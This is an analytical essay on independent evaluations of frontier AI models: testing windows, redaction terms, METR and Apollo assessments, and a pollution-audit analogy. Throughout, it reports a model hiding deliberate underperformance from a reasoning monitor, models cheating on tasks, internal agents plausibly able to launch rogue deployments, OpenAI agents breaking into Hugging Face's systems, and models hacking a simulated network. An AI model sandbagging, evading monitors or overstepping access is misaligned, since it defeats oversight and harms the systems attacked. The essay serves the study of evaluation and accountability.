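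OpenAI would have to lower that threshold by a third to change the result, so its exact value matters less than the choice of test. Predicting mutations in a harmless protein stands in for designing a pathogen, much as a regular heartbeat stood in for survival in the drug trials. OpenAI calls the test a proxy and thinks a low score may indicate limited Critical abilities. To check that, outsiders would need their own test of pathogen design, which would be dangerous to build.

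### Who approves the report

An evaluator's freedom to publish depends on its agreement with the developer. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report because METR had received sensitive information. This gave OpenAI the power to block a finding, though it does not mean that OpenAI changed one.

SecureBio has stricter terms. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. It also promises to disclose how long it had access to the model.

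### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

The public learned about SecureBio's test of Astra because of that last commitment. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received "4 business days (6 calendar days)". AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped write, says that independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days.

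Short tests are common. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

Even in four days, SecureBio found that Astra scored 57.8% on a test of practical virology, the highest score SecureBio had seen. A version of Astra without trained refusals gave the first answer to earn full marks on the task of getting past DNA suppliers' checks. SecureBio's experts were concerned about that answer's efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether anyone could use it.

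A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success may be enough. A short test that finds no such ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. OpenAI similarly calls all its evaluations a lower bound on what Astra might do.

Testing time can matter a lot. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 200 attempts to get round it, and a team can make 40 attempts a day.

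| Business days | Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 55% |
| 5 | 200 | 63% |
| 20 | 800 | 98% |

In this example, cutting testing from five days to four makes much less difference than cutting it from 20 to five. Real testers learn from each attempt, so later days may be more useful than the table shows. Automated tests can run over a weekend, but experts who question a model by hand usually need working days. Three of SecureBio's scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning GPT-5.5 by hand.

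OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, and nothing SecureBio might have found with more time would have lowered that, so its short test could not have misled anyone about that decision. More time could have mattered to the finding that Astra was not Critical. OpenAI based that finding on its own four tests, and four days of outside testing add little support to a claim that a model can't do something.

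The choice of tasks can also change a comparison, whether or not lack of time was the reason here. SecureBio asks models to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, and had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance. In the comparison that OpenAI published, Astra scored 83% and Sol 69% "across the same six tasks". Astra's lead is 14 points in that comparison, but its score is only one point above Sol's earlier result. The two figures for Sol may come from different tasks or different versions of the model.

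OpenAI's system card gives SecureBio's scores but omits the number of days and the reduction in scope, which OpenAI could have stated in a sentence. The card is more open about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which examined abilities that might help Astra escape monitoring. OpenAI says the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own). It adds that the institute did not test whether Astra successfully evades monitors and makes no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

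### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 to find out whether the model, or slightly improved successors, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It concluded that this was very unlikely without a sharp break in the trend or a significant change in how OpenAI built and used its models. Time was not the main limit on the evaluation.

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes. The score alone could not support METR's conclusion, because the model might have done badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), or OpenAI might have known how to get much better work out of it.

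METR dealt with these possibilities in two ways, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, though it had often cheated on tasks. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

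METR relied on similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of them. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

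The argument for low risk in that second evaluation depends on evidence from several sources:

1. The model had a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes, according to METR's tests.
2. Nothing hid a much greater ability, according to METR's reading of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's assurances.
3. If past trends held, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon below 20 hours six months later, according to METR's projection and confidential information from OpenAI.
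4. Models at that level would be unlikely to cause either of the two dangers, in METR's judgement.
5. The risk from the next six months of development was therefore very low, unless the trend broke.

If OpenAI's assurances were wrong, the second step could fail even if all of METR's measurements were accurate. METR's worst-case projection was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, so an undisclosed technique that multiplied this by 1.5 would take it past 20 hours. METR's argument would then no longer cover the models, though this wouldn't make them dangerous, since METR considered even 20 hours too low for that. Time horizons had been doubling every four to seven months, so a 1.5-fold increase represents only about two to four months of progress.

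An accountant who couldn't check something this important might have to qualify her opinion. METR similarly listed the assurances and stated that it had not checked them. Publishing an assurance also makes it easier to hold a company accountable later if the assurance proves false.

Evaluators may soon have to rely more on what developers tell them about a model's training, because reading the model's reasoning may no longer reveal whether it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test and to hide this from a program that read its reasoning. The program caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it would do this unprompted.

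### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its job was to judge an argument. A risk report is a developer's written case for how dangerous its models are and why the risk is acceptable. METR had reviewed an earlier one, on sabotage, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

In the section under review, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR read the section, further non-public material from Anthropic and some non-public information from a previous review. It concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

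Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", an error that matters more in a small survey.

METR had another reason to distrust such surveys because its own research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a trial described in its mid-2025 progress report, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The civil servants who estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day may have made a similar mistake.

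METR criticised the question Anthropic had set itself as well as its answer. Anthropic's argument was about models that fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model might substantially speed up AI research well before that, which could contribute to the same danger. A reviewer who only checked whether Anthropic had answered its own question would have missed this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also considered evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A headline saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic, or only that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, would be accurate but misleading.

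METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote an updated review to cover the expected changes. It published both reviews with an explanation of the differences, and recommends the original review, which assesses the report as METR first received it. This keeps readers from thinking the criticism was wrong when the developer has since fixed the faults.

The case is evidence that a developer can set the question and still get an unfavorable answer. Anthropic supplied the claim, the argument and most of the evidence under review, yet METR published a finding that the argument was inadequate. METR could do so partly because it was free to question the reasoning and had its own test results to compare with Anthropic's.

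This review is only one case, and it put fairly little pressure on the developer. The model was already on the market, so the review could not delay its release, and METR agreed with the main conclusion. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but it uses free access to models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. A review that found the risk unacceptable before a release would be a better test of independence.

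### Are the developers' reasons good enough?

Developers have four main reasons for limiting outside tests: security, confidentiality, release dates and a shortage of experts. Each justifies only some limits.

Security is a good reason to restrict who handles a model. A version of Astra without trained refusals could be useful to a terrorist, so the Frontier Model Forum expects evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. Evaluators also withhold information for security reasons. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes how Astra found a flaw in a widely used database program and wrote a working attack on it. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws Astra found may still exist in systems people are using. But security is not a reason to leave out of a system card how many days a test lasted.

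A developer can protect trade secrets, such as its training data and its plans for future models, without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. METR read Anthropic's private material and published a critical review, and SecureBio removes confidential details but keeps bad results. OpenAI's lawyers had an obvious reason to check METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for secrets, but it is less clear why the communications team, which manages the company's public image, also had to approve it.

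The rule of minimum necessary information is hard to apply because someone, usually the developer, has to decide what is necessary before the evaluator knows what she will find. If METR had received only the public version of Anthropic's evidence, it could still have criticised the survey's size, but it might have missed problems that only the private material revealed.

If outsiders test a model months before release, they examine a version that the developer will change, but if they wait for the final version, they have only days. Delaying the release would give them more time, but rivals may release their own models in the meantime, putting the developer at a disadvantage. Still, the developer chooses the date, and it could let outsiders run their full set of tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

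A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, and SecureBio then tested the model's biology safeguards. It refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI therefore had a chance to improve the safeguards before everyone had access, although a staged release doesn't prevent misuse by the first users.

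Experts are scarce. An advocate of outside evaluation quoted by NPR says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and the Frontier Model Forum says people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. This scarcity explains why developers can't commission ten separate biology tests for every model, but not why evaluators get short notice, because a virologist with other commitments is easier to book a month ahead than a week ahead.

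Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". One likely reason they can set the terms even though evaluators are scarce is that a developer can release a model without any outside test, since NPR found no law that requires one. If SecureBio had refused to test Astra in four days, OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and the public would have known less about it.

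## Assessments inside AI companies and the questions agreed for them

An outsider who tests a nearly finished model learns little about how the developer uses AI in its own work. In 2026 a few organisations gained wider access, including to unreleased models, training records and staff. These embedded assessments usually last weeks or months. As with earlier tests, the developer and the assessors agree the question and the terms beforehand, including what the developer may remove from the report.

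### Rogue agents at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the process, and the companies chose to take part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

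METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that would withstand security measures well. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

METR assessed companies rather than products, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a powerful model for its own use. But the question left out many risks, such as criminals misusing a public chatbot or managers knowingly ordering an agent to do something dangerous.

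The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, such as the one that let OpenAI's communications team approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But each company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, any time before it approved the use of its private information.

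The option to leave silently could distort the result. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after reading METR's private report on it. The public report would describe the other four accurately, but the industry would look safer than it was. There is no evidence that any company did this, but readers would not expect to see evidence of a silent exit. METR could publish how many companies started, but there are so few large developers that readers might guess which one had left.

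METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers. Those relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR objected only to redactions it thought fairly important, sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Dropping a claim that can't be defended is good practice, whatever the motive. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would get little help from the report. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The reader is probably right about access but not about money, since METR doesn't charge developers and announced about $71 million in new funding commitments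 in August.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's next large assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at one company, Anthropic. If AI accelerates its own development enough, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

Anthropic proposed the work. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company "kicked off the process" earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR also wanted the question answered. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it recommends examining three subjects at any developer: acceleration, whether models are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), and whether internal agents could get away with serious harm.

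Anthropic gave METR training data, figures on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

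Part of the evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range is wider, probably because a confidence interval doesn't allow for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

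The choice of models also affected the result. An Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. An outsider without access to the unreleased models would therefore have had trouble finding what METR found, however good the analysis.

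METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

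### Anthropic's public account

Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

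It would be easy to think that METR's doubling contradicts Anthropic's statement directly, but the two use different comparators. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period. On a simple reading of METR's figures, AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, so without that contribution the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one instead of 2.0:

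2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the added help from AI, which is less than double. This calculation ignores the help AI already gave in the earlier period, so its full effect is probably larger. METR's figures also describe October, two months after Anthropic's August report. The criticism of that report therefore relies mainly on METR's comparison of the public text with the private evidence, which readers can't make themselves.

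### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report on acceleration. METR could disclose any redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German an opening statement in which METR says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss, and said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

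McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He added that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its decision.

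The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold the methods behind the acceleration. But outsiders can't tell whether it justifies every redaction, and Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The redactions did not stop METR from reporting the doubling and criticising the August report. After reading the results, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

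Like METR, auditors don't publish all their evidence, but regulators can inspect auditors' work. METR's evidence was also harder to interpret than a stock count. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert with the same documents might have reached a noticeably different estimate.

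METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. The conclusion is especially hard to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. A government deciding how quickly to write new rules might care more about that analysis than about whether the past year's acceleration was 1.7 or 1.9.

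### OpenAI's first visitors

OpenAI's early embedded work had tighter terms. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but could work only on site, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

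OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers agreed to this and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Security justifies a short public summary, but saying that OpenAI had removed something seems unlikely to have endangered anyone.

In July OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that their time on site grew from two days to six, and that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

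Pressure on developers grew after details of the attack came out. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. This pledge was separate from METR's work on acceleration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

### From September's priorities to November's agreements

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with them, wrote the document. Much of it concerns "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli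 a terze parti* reports that, under the principles, the two sides should define and agree the assessment questions, and access should be proportionate and respect security and intellectual property.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all research organisations that study AI models. The table lists each organisation's question and the main limit on its work.

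| Assessor | Question | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
| Goodfire | What does the inside of a model reveal about problems during training? | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | What misbehaviour appeared in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its tests missed? | One training run |
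| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks.)

OpenAI said in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

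Starting with the largest run is sensible because it may well contain the most serious problems. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments to follow up unexpected findings. But even an excellent assessment of one run won't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave elsewhere or how the company responds when they do. OpenAI's footnote is useful because readers learn of this limit before there are any results.

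Apollo's question consists of four claims for it to test:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI would like these statements to be true, but Apollo can still reject them as worded. A single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third statement, but showing that the statement is true is much harder because an unrecorded attempt would look the same as no attempt.

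Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than assurance. It will help OpenAI debug its models and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If it did refuse, Goodfire presumably values its independence, though the possibility of a future sale could also give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

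The agreements cover only part of what OpenAI listed in September.

| September priority | What the November agreements cover |
|---|---|
| Safety cases: whether the evidence holds up, staff follow the conditions and training rewards deception | The evidence and the training, but no check on whether staff follow the conditions |
| Safeguards inside the company and for the public | Mainly detection of misbehaving models inside the company |
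| Dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement | No agreement |
| Serious misalignment incidents | Flagged behaviour and one training run, but no general review of incidents |

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it has started with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Four small teams could not have covered the whole list in a few months, and other outsiders already test for dangerous abilities before release. A more serious gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this an evaluator's main job. The closest so far is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which is due to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

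### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees they meet. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

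Three former OpenAI safety researchers said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted, and that Altman's commitment had been weakened. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. They may therefore resent the company, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders.

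OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Developers also worry that evaluators might pass secrets to rivals, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

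Those are good reasons for some restrictions, but they don't make the access employee-like. OpenAI would have a better case if it described the agreements as a pilot that falls short of the September promise and gave a date for the rest. It could also fairly say that the agreements help meet a different commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a White House accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements help meet that commitment, but maintains that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

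How much the missing access matters depends on the question. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests mostly from the tests and their results. Apollo needs Slack access more, because an employee might mention a model's odd behaviour to a colleague without logging it anywhere. Searching staff messages would be intrusive and would expose unrelated business, but without that search, Apollo's check on whether models have attempted subversion relies more on OpenAI's records.

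### Redaction rights compared

In all of these engagements whose terms are public, the developer could remove information, but the assessors differed in how much they could tell readers about the removals.

| Engagement | What the developer may remove | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Non-public information about itself | METR noted removals it judged highly relevant |
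| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

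Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but an unfavourable finding can also contain confidential information, and the two sides then have to agree on which of the two is the reason for the request.

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that her team ignored several warnings about a model, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a true account from the public if Apollo can't find records to support it.

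No results yet show how OpenAI will use these powers under the November agreements. On 5 December 2026 METR's home page still featured the Anthropic assessment as its latest, and Apollo's four months are unlikely to end before spring 2027. Apollo has promised two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

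## Who else could set the question for AI evaluations

OpenAI agreed the questions for its November assessments with four organisations it had chosen. Legislators, public institutes or the managers of a shared fund could take over some of that control, and evaluators could gain more of it by refusing weak terms. The best evidence of what changes when companies can't pick their own auditors comes from factories in western India.

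### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, in which some of the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

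The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for a false report, and they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

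The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
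4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. Factories also cut their pollution under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the most risk from the regulator.

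Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and their reports were more truthful under the new one. So the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. But the experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks the readings.

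None of the changes affected the question the auditors had to answer. Regulations fixed the format of the report and the list of pollutants for both groups, so if a factory released a chemical that wasn't on the list, even an honest auditor would have missed it. Auditors in both groups also arranged their visits in advance, which gave a factory time to switch on its filters. The result is evidence about how auditors should be paid, chosen and checked, but not about who should decide what to measure.

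It may also transfer poorly to AI. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and get a similar number, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic depended too much on judgement for anyone to check it that way.

The proposals for AI each take a different set of the five powers from the developer.

| Arrangement | What it takes from the developer | What the developer usually keeps |
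|---|---|---|
| A law requiring outside audits | Part of the question, and sometimes the list of eligible evaluators | Payment and the final choice of evaluator |
| A public testing institute | Question, payment, evaluator and method | Access to unreleased models |
| A standard shared by evaluators | Some control over method and publication | The question, the choice of evaluator and access |
| "Frontier AI auditing" | Method, and the power to keep the scope fixed | Payment, until somebody finds a substitute |
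| Pooled funding | Payment, and perhaps the choice of evaluator | Access, and the question unless the fund writes it |
| Legal protection for uninvited testers | All five | Access to anything it hasn't released |

### What laws require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and they can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that a company that signs the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or it has searched and found nobody qualified.

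The Code partly sets the question by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each company writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office also held a workshop to work out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

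American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law, and neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

Illinois and Congress have considered going further. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compared SB 315, which Illinois had recently passed, with a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. The table lists both with the other rules. It also lists a pledge that NPR reported six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made at the White House in September.

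| Rule | What an outsider must assess | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The named risks, with exceptions | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The developer, which writes the framework |
| Draft federal bill, June 2026 | The same, and whether its measures are adequate against catastrophic risks | A licensed verification organisation |
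| White House pledge, September 2026 | The company's safety practices | Not specified |

The third and fourth rows differ greatly. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking skill before release, and does so, but the framework doesn't mention models used only internally. An auditor who asks whether the company kept its promise will find that it did, while one who asks whether the promise was adequate can object that it leaves out the internal models.

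The federal draft would therefore shift more control over the question than any of the other rules. As released, it did not require companies to follow the auditor's advice, although a congressional aide told Transformer that the version to be introduced would. The bill would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. That is a serious drawback if the federal system turns out weak, because states could not then pass stronger rules. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, so the bill was far from becoming law.

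Under the draft, developers would have to retain a licensed organisation for regular audits. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, yet nearly a third of their audits contained a false pass. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little to stop a company from seeking out a lenient one unless someone else assigns the auditor.

A legal duty also needs enforcing. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, though the penalty could be closure. These plants usually claimed that the rule didn't cover them, much as employers can decide that New York City's law on hiring tools doesn't apply to them.

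### What the UK institute chooses for itself

A public institute can set its own questions and fund the work with taxes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test how well AI models can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help.

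AISI designed the network with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. The model had to take control of the fictional company's research computers. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no weakness planted for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

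Twelve out of 12 is strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage it only about one time in 20. But more attempts on the same network would reveal nothing about a different one, and AISI was open about how this one differed from a real company's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
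- The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start.

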